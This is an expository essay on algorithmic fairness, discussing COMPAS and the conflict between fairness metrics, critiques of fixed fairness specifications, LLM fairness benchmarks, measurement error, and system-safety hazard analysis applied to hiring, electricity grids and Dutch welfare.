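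Some other recent searches for bias are open-ended in only one respect. *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025) looks for any association that a model makes with a group, but the groups come from a fixed list of genders, races and religions. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) sorts models' answers into types of bias derived from reading the answers, and acknowledges that the types are not exhaustive. *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* (2026) extracts patterns from the texts instead of choosing signs of bias beforehand, so it might reveal subtle condescension that a list of offensive words would miss. All of these methods test only the model's output, so none would detect a manager who ignores some of the candidates that a model recommends.

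### What a feasible audit could promise

An auditor can make a useful promise by stating exactly what the audit covers. For the employer with an overall interview rate of 50%, the promise might cover every subgroup that can be defined by ten named characteristics and makes up at least 5% of applicants. The auditor would compare each subgroup's interview rate with the overall rate, so the result would include the manager's decisions as well as the model's. The auditor could promise an 80% chance of detecting any subgroup whose true rate is 40% or lower, with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm.

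By the earlier calculation, the smallest subgroup would need about 830 people, so the employer would need nearly 17,000 applicants. If the auditor promised to detect only rates of 30% or lower, about 4,000 applicants would be enough. A smaller employer would have to test fewer characteristics, test only larger subgroups, or pool its records with those of similar employers. Pooling could hide differences between the employers.

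The people who commission the audit, preferably together with the people the system affects, would have to choose the ten characteristics and justify using interview rates as the measure. They can change the list for the next audit, since complaints, bounties, clustering and automated searches can suggest other characteristics. The auditor should test each suggestion on new cases, because a disparity will usually look larger than it is in the records that first made it look suspicious.

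## What goes wrong when fairness is fixed as a specification in advance?

An auditor who promises to compare interview rates has chosen one metric, but someone else could reasonably have chosen another. In the dispute over the COMPAS risk score, both sides had correct figures but drew opposite conclusions. The dispute is a natural test of the output view's claim that no combination of metric, list of groups and threshold chosen in advance can be enough.

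### COMPAS and the conflict between metrics

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, then checked whether each defendant was arrested again within two years. The base rate is the share of each group rearrested in that time.

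| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the error rates. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the tool had roughly equal precision for Black and white defendants, so a flag meant much the same for both. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) proved that a tool with equal precision across groups must have unequal error rates when the groups' base rates differ.

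The proof takes a few lines. In a group of N people with base rate p, the tool correctly flags p × N × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

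Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending has a precision of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in two groups of 100 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In the first group it makes 40 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, so it wrongly flags 20% of the 50 people who do not reoffend. In the second it makes 16 correct flags and 4 wrong ones, so it wrongly flags 5% of the 80 who do not. The invented employer's groups also had base rates of 50% and 20%, with equal error rates and unequal precision. Equalizing the precision would have made at least one of the error rates unequal. A useful tool can have equal precision and equal error rates across groups only if the base rates are equal or it never flags anyone wrongly.

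The formula also shows how much of the COMPAS gap the base rates explain. If the tool's overall precision (61%) and overall false negative rate (37%) had applied to both groups, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Critics who thought ProPublica's cut-off of 4 was too low suggested 7, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance there too. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar conflict for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). As Chouldechova explains their result, if a score means the same risk in both groups, its average cannot also be equal between the groups for both reoffenders and non-reoffenders.

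Which metric matters depends partly on who is asking. A judge deciding how far to trust a flag needs the precision, while a defendant who would not reoffend cares about the false positive rate. Chouldechova shows that if every flagged defendant receives a harsher penalty, the average extra penalty for those who would not reoffend depends directly on that rate. If judges jailed every flagged defendant for 100 days and released everyone else, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend an average of 45 days in jail, compared with 23 for white defendants who would not reoffend.

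The proof rules out a specification that demands every kind of equality at once. A county can still choose equal false positive rates, explain why, and accept unequal precision. The claim that specifications fail in general needs other arguments.

### Five ways to leave out the court

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) blame abstraction, the programmer's habit of describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. They argue that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems such as criminal justice, so applying the words to a tool alone is a category error. They describe five traps that follow from this mistake.

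In the framing trap, designers fail to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. A vendor might guarantee that a risk tool with certain thresholds will keep racial disparity below some percentage. The guarantee can fail if judges follow the tool only some of the time, as they did in Kentucky.

The portability trap is reusing a solution in a setting with different needs. A false positive in résumé screening gives the employer a little extra work, but in court it can keep someone in jail. Even two courts may have different concerns, so a definition of fairness that suits one may not suit the other.

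The formalism trap is treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of fairness. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, and a statistic about who lost their job cannot distinguish the two. The four-fifths rule also loses its legal context when software checks only whether one group's selection rate is at least 80% of another's. In US law, falling below that threshold only begins an argument. The employer can reply that its test is related to the job, and the worker can then point to an equally effective, less discriminatory test that the employer refused to use.

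In the ripple effect trap, designers also overlook how a new tool changes the people around it. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven purposes of punishment, including rehabilitation and deterrence. A risk score measures only how dangerous someone may be, so judges who see it may come to give more weight to confining dangerous people. Finally, in the solutionism trap, designers never consider that the best answer may involve no technology. They might build a better predictor of missed court dates without asking whether missing court is mostly a sign of poverty.

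Not all of this counts against fixing a specification in advance. A county could require that Black and white defendants with similar charges and records go to jail at similar rates, and check this in the jail's records. This rule would avoid the framing trap, though it is as rigid as any other. The portability trap is a reason to write a new specification for each place. The formalism trap is more serious, because it implies that any metric will leave out part of what people mean by fairness, wherever someone measures it. Selbst and colleagues warn against declaring the problem solved because the software contains a definition of fairness, but they do not conclude that researchers should give up mathematics.

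### Assumptions behind the trade-off between fairness and accuracy

Many researchers treat fairness as something that a developer buys with accuracy, and look for the best exchange rate. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, identify four assumptions that this work usually leaves unstated:

- Fairness and accuracy are inherently opposed.
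- Strict numerical equality is an adequate model of fairness.
- Researchers can measure both fairness and accuracy without considering history.
- Collecting more data about disadvantaged people is a reasonable way to soften the trade-off.

Treating historical records as correct can make fairness and accuracy seem to conflict when they don't. Suppose a bank's records on 100 Black applicants wrongly mark 20 creditworthy people as defaulters because of past discrimination. Measured against those records, a model that repeats them is 100% accurate, and a model that judges every applicant correctly is 80% accurate. The bank would conclude that fairness lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, even though the fairer model makes no mistakes.

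Equality can also be the wrong target. Supporters of affirmative action want universities to take past disadvantage into account, and a metric that only compares numbers between groups can't represent that reason. Some researchers suggest collecting extra data about the disadvantaged group alone. Cooper and Abrams object that such groups are often already under more surveillance, and that disclosing a fact such as gender identity puts a greater burden on transgender people than on others. They also criticise research that counts only a decision's immediate effects. Such research would miss the falling credit scores in Liu and colleagues' lending model.

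Cooper and Abrams use "emergent unfairness" to mean unfair results that follow from unexamined assumptions, which differs from the sense of "emergent" used here. Their criticism applies to one branch of research rather than to all specifications. As a remedy, they want researchers to state more in advance by writing down their moral assumptions as carefully as their mathematical ones, so that others can review them. They also want researchers to change those assumptions one at a time to see whether the conclusions still hold.

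### A fair algorithm in a harmful system

Even a specification with no hidden assumptions can concern the wrong thing. Software engineers distinguish a requirement, which describes the change people want in the world, from the specification of the machine meant to bring it about. Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) use this distinction in *POTs* to argue that a machine can satisfy a fair specification while the world remains unfair. Suppose a program allocates police officers fairly between neighbourhoods. If encounters with the police are more dangerous for minorities, the same number of patrols will harm them more.

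Some of the people harmed may not appear in the data. A rental platform such as Airbnb could accept guests from different groups at equal rates while rents rise for neighbours who have never used it. In other cases the system distributes something that is bad for everyone. Unsafe housing stays unsafe however fairly a program distributes it, and face-recognition surveillance that works equally well on every skin colour still reduces everyone's privacy.

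Kulynych and colleagues also model a well-meaning company that tries to maximise the benefit to society but has a slightly wrong formula for it. Under certain mathematical conditions, the lost benefit grows with roughly the square of a small error. Halving the error then cuts the loss to about a quarter, so a specification that is nearly right may do little damage. But leaving out everyone who is not a customer is not a small error, and Kulynych and colleagues doubt that any formula could capture all human needs.

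In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) applies similar reasoning to COMPAS and imagines that ProPublica had found no racial gap. The county would still have been jailing people for crimes they had not yet committed. Narayanan argues that comparing groups cannot settle whether this is unjust, and he leaves open whether it always is. He cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even short jail stays do great harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. If this is right, equal error rates would only spread unjustified detention evenly across racial groups.

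Journalists found that one video-analysis hiring tool gave a candidate a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Bias audits can miss such arbitrary scoring, since even a tool that scored people at random would pass most of them. Narayanan thinks these tools demean candidates by making them perform for a machine, and he notes that employers use them mostly for low-paid work in shops and call centres. A metric that compares applicants for one job will not show that this burden falls mainly on people with lower incomes.

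Narayanan concludes that asking whether an algorithm is fair is "effectively a category error", as Selbst and colleagues had already argued. He would rather ask how to design the whole organisation, including its staff, appeals and software. The charge seems too strong. A category error is a question that makes no sense, such as what colour Tuesday is, but a scoring rule that subtracts ten points from every woman is unfair in the ordinary sense. Narayanan himself lists a few cases that people can adequately understand as discriminatory algorithms, including Amazon's résumé screener and Meta's delivery of ads. His evidence better supports the weaker claim that a model's statistics are a poor guide to what happens to people.

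### Choosing values before seeing the policies

Narayanan's other argument challenges specifications more directly. In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom wrote that public officials make policy by comparing a few specific options and agreeing on one, often without agreeing on why it is best. In theory, they would agree on their values first and then look for the policy that best serves those values.

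Lindblom thought people have to find out what they value by choosing between policies, because how much they care about one value depends on how much of another they must give up. Few people could say in general whether they prefer liberty to safety, but they may well have an opinion about whether to jail 100 more people to prevent five burglaries, and a different opinion if it would prevent 50.

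A machine-learning model needs an objective before it can produce a policy, so someone has to state the values when doing so is hardest. Narayanan worries that this task falls to whoever argues most persistently, or to programmers who choose what is technically convenient. He reports that the move to algorithms in allocating organs for transplant favoured the number of lives or years of life saved over other moral considerations, such as how deserving a patient is, and that the public hardly noticed.

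People who agree on the values may still disagree about how much equality is right. In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery only in certain neighbourhoods, and an investigation found that a Black resident's chance of living in an eligible area was less than half a white resident's. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the result unjust because it perpetuates old inequalities, but asks how much of a country's history one company must repair, and who should decide. Scholars can define fairness in a way that supports almost any answer. He thinks the decision should be made through democratic politics.

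Rules fixed in advance can be useful even if Lindblom is right. Legislators, for example, set speed limits without knowing about each journey. But a speed limit is a specific policy, and legislators can estimate how many deaths and how much delay each limit would cause. A fairness threshold is harder to choose well if nobody has worked out how it would affect the people concerned.

### When treating groups identically is the mistake

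Developers of language models have often specified that a model's answer should not change when the group in the question does. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 rewarded identical treatment. They argue that identical treatment is sometimes wrong. For example, US law lets a synagogue prefer Jewish candidates for a post directing its policies. A shop that bans headwear can stop an employee from wearing a baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab.

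Wang and colleagues wrote eight tests of 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four tests concern facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four depend on values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. There are two scores:

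difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for one

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where none is called for)

A model that always distinguished between the groups, and picked the right group whenever a distinction was called for, would score 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness. A model that guessed would score a third on both.

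The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored a near-perfect 0.95 or above on two popular older tests, but rarely more than 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models were better at telling the two kinds of question apart, but no better at recognising real differences. Instructions to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. After such an instruction, some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation said that neither sex was.

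These models are several generations old, and multiple-choice answers may not predict how a model behaves in conversation. The tests about values also rest on positions that many people reject, for instance on affirmative action, so Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the tests that fit their purpose and not to average them. The factual tests are harder to dispute, and on those tests a specification meant to prevent bias led models to give false answers.

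Instructing models to pay more attention to group differences did not work either. It raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, and Wang and colleagues doubt that any single instruction could tell a model when a distinction is appropriate. This supports the output view's claim that the right notion of fairness varies with the situation. But the researchers showed this by writing down 16,000 correct answers in advance, so fairness can be specified in advance if the specification is detailed enough to include the context.

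### How measurement error affects a metric

An organisation that has chosen a suitable metric still has to calculate it from imperfect records. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, checked 14 datasets commonly used in fairness research for three faults. The recorded outcome may be only a stand-in for the real one, as an arrest is for a crime. The records may cover only some people, such as the borrowers a bank approved. Or the organisation's other decisions may have influenced the outcome, as when a bank charges one group higher interest and so makes its members more likely to default. Every dataset had at least one of these faults, and about 60% had all three.

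Fawkes and colleagues then calculated how far each metric could be from its true value if a given share of the records were wrong. For a model trained to have equal error rates on US income data, they assumed that up to 5% of the labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing. Under those assumptions, the true gap could be the largest possible. Across the datasets, equal precision was the most fragile metric and equal selection rates were the most robust, because calculating selection rates does not require knowing the outcome.

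ProPublica's figures show the same pattern. Suppose up to 5% of each group committed a new crime without being caught. If COMPAS had flagged all of these people, its false positive rate would be lower than measured and its precision higher, but if it had flagged none, its false positive rate would be higher than measured.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, as measured | 44.8% | 23.5% |
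| False positive rate, possible range | 38.5–50.0% | 16.6–25.6% |
| Precision, as measured | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Precision, possible range | 63.0–71.5% | 59.1–73.5% |

The ranges for the false positive rate do not overlap, so an error of 5% could not have created the gap that ProPublica reported. Creating it would take an error of about 11% in each group, distributed in the most misleading way. The ranges for precision do overlap, so nobody could tell from these records which group's flags were more reliable. An error of 5% is plausible, since ProPublica found that 3.75% of a sample of its own records matched a score to the wrong criminal history.

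*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a separate mistake, in how the journalists assembled the data, had a similar effect and raised the apparent rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the precision considerably but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates. The false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate only from people who did, so neither depends on the share of reoffenders in the data.

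These results are a reason not to treat a threshold as a precise test. A rule that error rates must be within 5 points of each other means little if errors in the records could move the gap by 15. The results aren't a reason to reject metrics, and robustness doesn't justify choosing one, because equal selection rates may be the wrong goal for a court. Fawkes and colleagues recommend publishing the metric with its possible range and the assumptions behind that range.

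### The case for stating criteria anyway

*Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, pairs Narayanan's chapter with one by Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. According to the editors, Mitchell argues that making algorithms fair is a morally important aim but that no system can be "absolutely and wholly fair". On this view, a developer can make an algorithm fairer but cannot prove it fair and treat the work as complete.

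Narayanan also sees a use for metrics. In the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, he and his co-authors called unequal error rates meaningful, but argued that metrics are at best diagnostics that may reveal discrimination and should not be treated as constraints to satisfy. An investigator who used the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates as a diagnostic would ask why the base rates differ and whether the police arrest Black residents more readily. If equal rates were a constraint, the system could satisfy it by wrongly flagging another 318 white defendants, which would leave no Black defendant better off.

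But a diagnostic also needs a criterion for which gaps are worth investigating. An organisation that chooses the criterion after seeing the results can usually find a reason to ignore them. Outsiders could test Meta's ad delivery against its legal settlement because the settlement stated a metric and a limit. Amsterdam's officials had said beforehand how they would measure bias, which made it hard for them to continue the Smart Check pilot after it failed. A person who believes a system is unfair has little to appeal to if the organisation never said what fairness would require.

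Narayanan accepts much of this. He points out that a traditional bureaucracy can leave its values unstated but an automated one must make them explicit. He calls for ways to specify goals that software can follow, that the public can understand, and that reflect a compromise between the people concerned. He adds that these people may have to settle the goals while developers build and test the model, so that everyone can see the effects of each choice. In Broward County, officials could have compared several versions of a risk tool by how many people they would jail under each, how many of those people would not have reoffended, and how both numbers differed by race. They would then have been choosing between policies, as Lindblom thought people must, and could have published their choice as a specification.

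US discrimination law already combines a fixed threshold with case-by-case argument. Regulators set the four-fifths threshold before seeing any employer's figures, so an employer cannot pick a more flattering one afterwards. A ratio of selection rates below four-fifths does not prove discrimination, but it puts pressure on the employer to justify its selection test. A fairness specification could work the same way if the organisation had to explain any breach of the threshold and still had to answer complaints about harms that the metric does not measure.

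## If unfairness belongs to the whole system, who must find and prevent it?

To explain and correct a breach of its fairness threshold, an organisation needs someone who knows the cause and someone with the authority to fix it. Both are harder to arrange when several parties contribute to the breach. In Kentucky, legislators wrote the bail law, a tool sorted defendants by risk, and judges made the decisions, but none of them created the racial gap alone.

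Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long faced a similar problem, because a single accident can have causes in several organisations. They developed system safety, which treats safety as an emergent property of technology, people and institutions. Its methods help people decide who must prevent what before anyone is harmed.

### Hazard analysis step by step

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe two established methods. In the older one, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component or step could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. A failure scored 8, 5 and 9 gets 360, and engineers deal with the highest-scoring failures first. Because they examine one part at a time, they have to imagine how the parts might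 interact, and could easily miss a case like the job ad that reached fewer women because another advertiser outbid the employer.

System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, begins with the whole system and does not require anyone to estimate likelihoods. The invented employer from earlier sections, whose manager interviewed only half of the recommended applicants from group B, can illustrate the steps:

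1. **Name the unacceptable outcomes.** Engineers call these losses, and they call the states of the system that could lead to them hazards. One loss would be that a suitable applicant misses out on a job because of their group. The hazard is that suitable people in group B are less likely to get an interview.
2. **Map who controls what.** Each controller, whether a person or a program, acts on some process and receives feedback about it. The model recommends applicants, the manager chooses whom to interview, and a personnel director instructs the manager.
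3. **Find the control actions that could lead to a hazard.** A controller may fail to act, act wrongly or act at the wrong time. The manager might ignore a recommended applicant, or interview people from group B only after choosing someone for the job.
4. **Work out why that might happen, then assign constraints and responsibilities.** The employer might require equal interview rates for recommended applicants from both groups. The director would compare recommendations with interviews every month and have the power to reopen a shortlist.

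The map in the second step can reveal a problem before anyone knows whether the manager is biased. If the director receives audits of the model but no figures on interviews, nobody who could correct the manager would notice the hazard.

### Rationing capacity on the electricity grid

De Winkel, Kernahan and Dobbe (2025), in *Towards a system-theoretic approach to algorithmic (un)fairness*, applied ideas from system safety to algorithms that ration capacity on congested electricity grids, which cannot carry all the electricity people want to send through them. In early 2025, about 10,000 large users and 7,500 generation projects in the Netherlands were waiting for a connection, as de Winkel, Lukszo and colleagues report in *The power of assumptions* (2026). Grid operators can fit more customers onto existing cables if they sometimes tell solar farms to produce less or households to use less.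 The operators are developing algorithms to decide whom to restrict and when.

Most research on algorithmic fairness concerns fields such as hiring and criminal justice, where people already argue from established norms. The grid has few such norms. De Winkel and colleagues identify three resulting challenges: anticipating unacceptably unfair outcomes, finding the factors that contribute to them, and deciding which interventions would prevent such outcomes and who is responsible for each intervention.

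The first challenge is difficult even with two solar installations. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Electrical Distribution Grids* (2025), de Winkel supposes that an operator must cut a total of 1 MW from installations with capacities of 2 MW and 20 MW. An equal split takes 0.5 MW from each, which is 25% of the small installation's capacity and 2.5% of the large one's. A proportional split takes 0.09 MW from the small one and 0.91 MW from the large one, or about 4.5% of each one's capacity. Both rules treat the owners equally in some sense, and researchers disagree about which is fairer. Other possible harms are harder to foresee. For example, an algorithm might repeatedly restrict the same households because of where they are on the grid.

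A simulation shows why the cause is hard to locate. De Winkel, Verdaasdonk and colleagues (*Group fairness in power systems computation*, 2026) used a year of electricity data from a Dutch neighbourhood to compare households with and without rooftop solar panels. They tested three rules for allocating reductions. The first minimised the total reduction, the second made reductions in proportion to each household's consumption or production, and the third minimised the largest reduction for any household. A household counted as doing well if it had few interruptions or received high compensation.

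Engineers describe the last two rules as "fairness-aware", but both favoured households with solar panels. The rule that minimised the total reduction came closest to equal results for the two groups. The advantage came mainly from compensation. Solar households received 30 cents for each kilowatt-hour the operator stopped them from producing, but only 10 cents for each one they sold. When the researchers lowered the compensation to 10 cents, the gap shrank under all three rules.

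However, shortening the cables between houses eliminated the voltage problems, and lowering the compensation then made no difference. The solar households' advantage therefore depended on the payment scheme and the physical grid together, and an engineer who examined only the allocation rule would have found neither cause.

The usual metrics did not reveal the gap either. One of them is Jain's index, which equals 1 when everyone bears the same burden:

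Jain's index = (sum of burdens)² / (number of households × sum of squared burdens)

Suppose two of four households each lose 1 kilowatt-hour. The index is 2² / (4 × 2), or 0.5, whether one or both of those households lack solar panels. In the simulation, the rule that came closest to equality between the groups scored worst on this index.

The simulation covered one small grid, and the researchers set tight limits so that the operator would have to intervene often. The size of the gap also depended on how they defined a good result. The simulation therefore shows that a payment scheme can undo a fair allocation rule, but not how often this happens on real grids.

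Any proposed remedy raises the third challenge, deciding who should act. Lower compensation would narrow the gap, but the operator could then cheaply restrict solar households more often than necessary. De Winkel and colleagues suggest that operators report each restriction and the grid conditions that triggered it, so that regulators can check whether it was needed. Regulators could also require operators to report the gap between groups and set a limit on it.

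*The power of assumptions* proposes dividing the work more broadly, with policymakers identifying the injustices to avoid in a particular place and engineers checking their designs for them. The people affected may have little say in either task. TNO Vector's *Grid congestion is not a fault in the system* observes that the people congestion hurts most, such as business owners who cannot expand, often do not control the system.

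### What practitioners made of safety methods

Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers spent about five minutes explaining each of two methods, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system theoretic process analysis (STPA), and about ten minutes discussing it. They concluded that both could give risk assessment a useful structure but would be difficult to fit into a fast-paced industry. Because the interviews recorded first impressions after a short introduction, they can't show whether either method prevents harm. An earlier study by Martelaro and co-authors, with eight participants, was more pessimistic and found that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

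The participants' accounts of their own work are better evidence, because they drew on years of experience. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products, so a review that delayed a launch was unwelcome. At some companies, teams could choose whether to have a review. One product manager did not know whether researchers or product managers should check that a test dataset was representative. Some reviewers had no power to act on what they found. Teams working without guidance asked what was "fair enough" and whether they would be liable if they got it wrong. After launch, companies had no rigorous way to discover harms unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them.

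Hazard analysis addresses some of these problems, because the analyst has to write down who controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. But a company that lets product teams ignore its reviewers can just as easily let them ignore a hazard analysis.

*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) adapted a simpler safety method to fairness and tried it on two real recruitment processes, one at an international machinery manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and the other at a school of a Swiss public university with about 150. The researchers interviewed personnel managers, diagrammed each process, and had the managers correct the diagrams. Two analysts then marked possible hazards separately and compared their findings.

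The analysts rated each hazard by its impact and likelihood, so a moderate harm built into the rules of a process counts as a high risk, while a critical harm that would require exceptional circumstances counts as a medium one. They also recorded the first later decision each hazard would affect, because that is the last chance to correct it before the unfairness spreads.

They found hazards in up to 27% of the elements of a process. Many of the hazards had nothing to do with AI. For example, an employer that advertises a job in only a few places gives some people less chance to apply, and a recruiter may favour candidates who seem familiar. The proposed remedies included independent reviews and collective decisions. The managers considered the hazards relevant and most of the remedies appropriate, though they warned that circumstances in their organisations might make the remedies hard to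 carry out.

Only three managers gave this feedback, one at the manufacturer and two at the university. The researchers did not test whether different analysts would rate the same hazards similarly. The managers' agreement shows that people who knew the process found the hazards believable, but it doesn't show that the hazards had harmed any applicants. In an earlier trial with 12 academics, one participant asked, "But how do we detect biases we don't know about?" Hazard analysts look at the whole process, but they can still miss hazards, as auditors with a fixed list can, because they can only record the ones they think of.

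### When people disagree about the losses

A hazard analysis starts by defining the losses to prevent, which is easier for an airliner than for a welfare office because nobody disputes that a crash is a loss. Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe encountered this difficulty in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, when they applied the hazard analysis method STPA to Dutch social security. Their six losses include a citizen wrongly receiving benefits and a citizen facing an unjust or disproportionate investigation. More investigations may reduce the first loss but cause more of the second, so someone has to decide how much of one to accept to avoid the other.

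In the early 2010s, Dutch governments concentrated on efficiency and fraud in the welfare system. After this contributed to a scandal over childcare benefits, they emphasized care and service more, and recently they have begun to shift back toward efficiency. A constraint on the system that seemed right in 2012 might have seemed cruel in 2022, although the system's tasks were much the same.

Segeren and colleagues did not set out to write specific constraints, and they reported that such constraints would have been difficult to formulate. They attributed the difficulty to the type of system and to the breadth of their analysis, which covered several organisations, so disagreement about values may be only part of the explanation. They first mapped each party's interests and powers to understand the disagreement. Groups representing citizens had little formal power, and the new Dutch supervisor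 for algorithms had none at the time.

People who disagree about losses may agree about some hazards. The analysis identified three: flawed logic in an algorithm, flawed information, and citizens who can't challenge a decision because they misunderstand the algorithm's role. A politician who wants more fraud investigations and one who wants fewer could both support correcting a wrong address in a database. Hazard analysis can therefore make progress on such faults while leaving the balance between fraud and intrusion to politics.

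### Does blaming the system let everyone off?

A more serious objection is that if unfairness comes from the whole system, each party can blame the others. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. A software company can say that its model only advises, a manager can say that the model made the recommendation, and a director can say that both passed their audits. Dolata and colleagues make this problem harder to solve by rejecting the search for a single bad actor. Someone who wants a remedy also has to know what to change, and no one can repair "the system" as a whole.

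The Dutch childcare benefits scandal suggests that an analysis of the whole system can still lead to particular faults. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and many fell into debt. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, used STPA to study how this happened and found three mechanisms:

- Several divisions entered and changed warnings in one central database according to different standards. Caseworkers could not tell who had entered a warning or acted on it.
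- The authority kept a list of people whom it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Its risk models automatically sent any warning about them to a caseworker, and until 2019 it also used the list to train and test those models. Being on the list therefore made a finding of fraud more likely, whether or not it was correct. People stayed on it for an average of 4.8 years.
- Staff marked some faulty tax returns with a "1x1" box, which meant that the case needed further assessment. Debt collectors thought it meant proven fraud and refused those people a personal payment plan.

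Each mechanism involves an interaction, but each also suggests a repair and someone who could have made it. Managers could have imposed one standard on the database, removed people from the list after a fixed period, and told the debt collectors what the box meant. Enbergs and colleagues show that investigators can find causes within a complicated system after a disaster, but not that the same method would have found them beforehand.

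The objection also treats responsibility for preventing a harm as the same thing as blame for causing it. An airline's safety director is responsible for guarding against faults that a manufacturer introduced, without being to blame for them. Similarly, Kentucky's court administrators could have had a duty to compare bail decisions by race across the state, even if no judge was to blame for the gap. If nobody has such a duty, the people who assigned the duties are responsible for the omission.

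Not every remedy requires a complete explanation of the unfairness. Because Meta controlled the ad auction, it could correct the audiences of housing ads regardless of what had skewed them. A remedy always needs someone who controls a part of the system that affects the outcome, but that part may not be the one that caused the problem.

### Tracing unfairness through the pipeline

Some researchers take a middle position between blaming the data and blaming the entire system. Black and Stoyanovich's collection of student readings, *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle*, includes a 2023 paper by Emily Black, Rakshit Naidu and others on this "pipeline-aware" approach. The pipeline is the series of choices developers make when they build a model: whether a model is suitable at all, what it should predict, which data to collect and how to prepare them, how to train and test the model,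 and how staff will use it.

When a model treats people unfairly, developers look for choices that may have contributed, change one, test the model again, and repeat this until the result is acceptable. For example, the hospital tool predicted costs, and changing what it predicted greatly reduced the bias. Developers continue testing after launch.

This approach accepts that unfairness can enter at many points but still expects developers to find out where. The paper presents evidence that this is difficult. In a graduate course, 37 students who had already studied machine learning heard a lecture about the pipeline, then spent half an hour analysing a problem in groups. They struggled to say where harm might come from and how to prevent it. One group defined its task as sending police to high-risk areas, which is a decision, not a prediction. Researchers have also given developers uneven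 help, concentrating on the statistical model and neglecting the choice of problem and what happens after launch.

The approach works best when one organisation makes most of the relevant choices. An employer whose job ad loses an auction can't inspect the winning advertiser's pipeline, and the developer of a bail tool doesn't choose the judges. In those cases, the broader map used in hazard analysis is more helpful.

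### Treatment and impact in US law

US discrimination law distinguishes two types of claim, which roughly concern inputs and outcomes. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race. Disparate impact means using a practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it. An employer that deliberately gives applicants of one race extra points commits disparate treatment even if the final hiring rates are equal, while one whose model never uses race can still be liable for disparate impact.

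The rule against disparate treatment can interfere with remedies for disparate impact. Many technical methods for equalizing results use people's race while training the model or set different thresholds for different groups, which may be disparate treatment. Black and her co-authors argue that pipeline-aware methods carry less legal risk, because developers can use data on race to compare several models without any of the models using it.

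Investigators did something similar at Upstart, a US lender whose model used information about applicants' education, including which college they attended. In 2020, Upstart agreed to an investigation with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the law firm Relman Colfax. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in how often the model selected Black and white applicants. They then trained models on different combinations of the available information to find one that was less discriminatory but predicted about as well.

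They found a less discriminatory model, but it was less accurate. Relman Colfax considered the loss acceptable, but the law had no settled rule on how much accuracy a lender must give up. The search also took so long that Upstart had already replaced the original model. Black and colleagues think better tools for locating the source of the disparity would have sped up the search, although nobody has tested this on the Upstart case.

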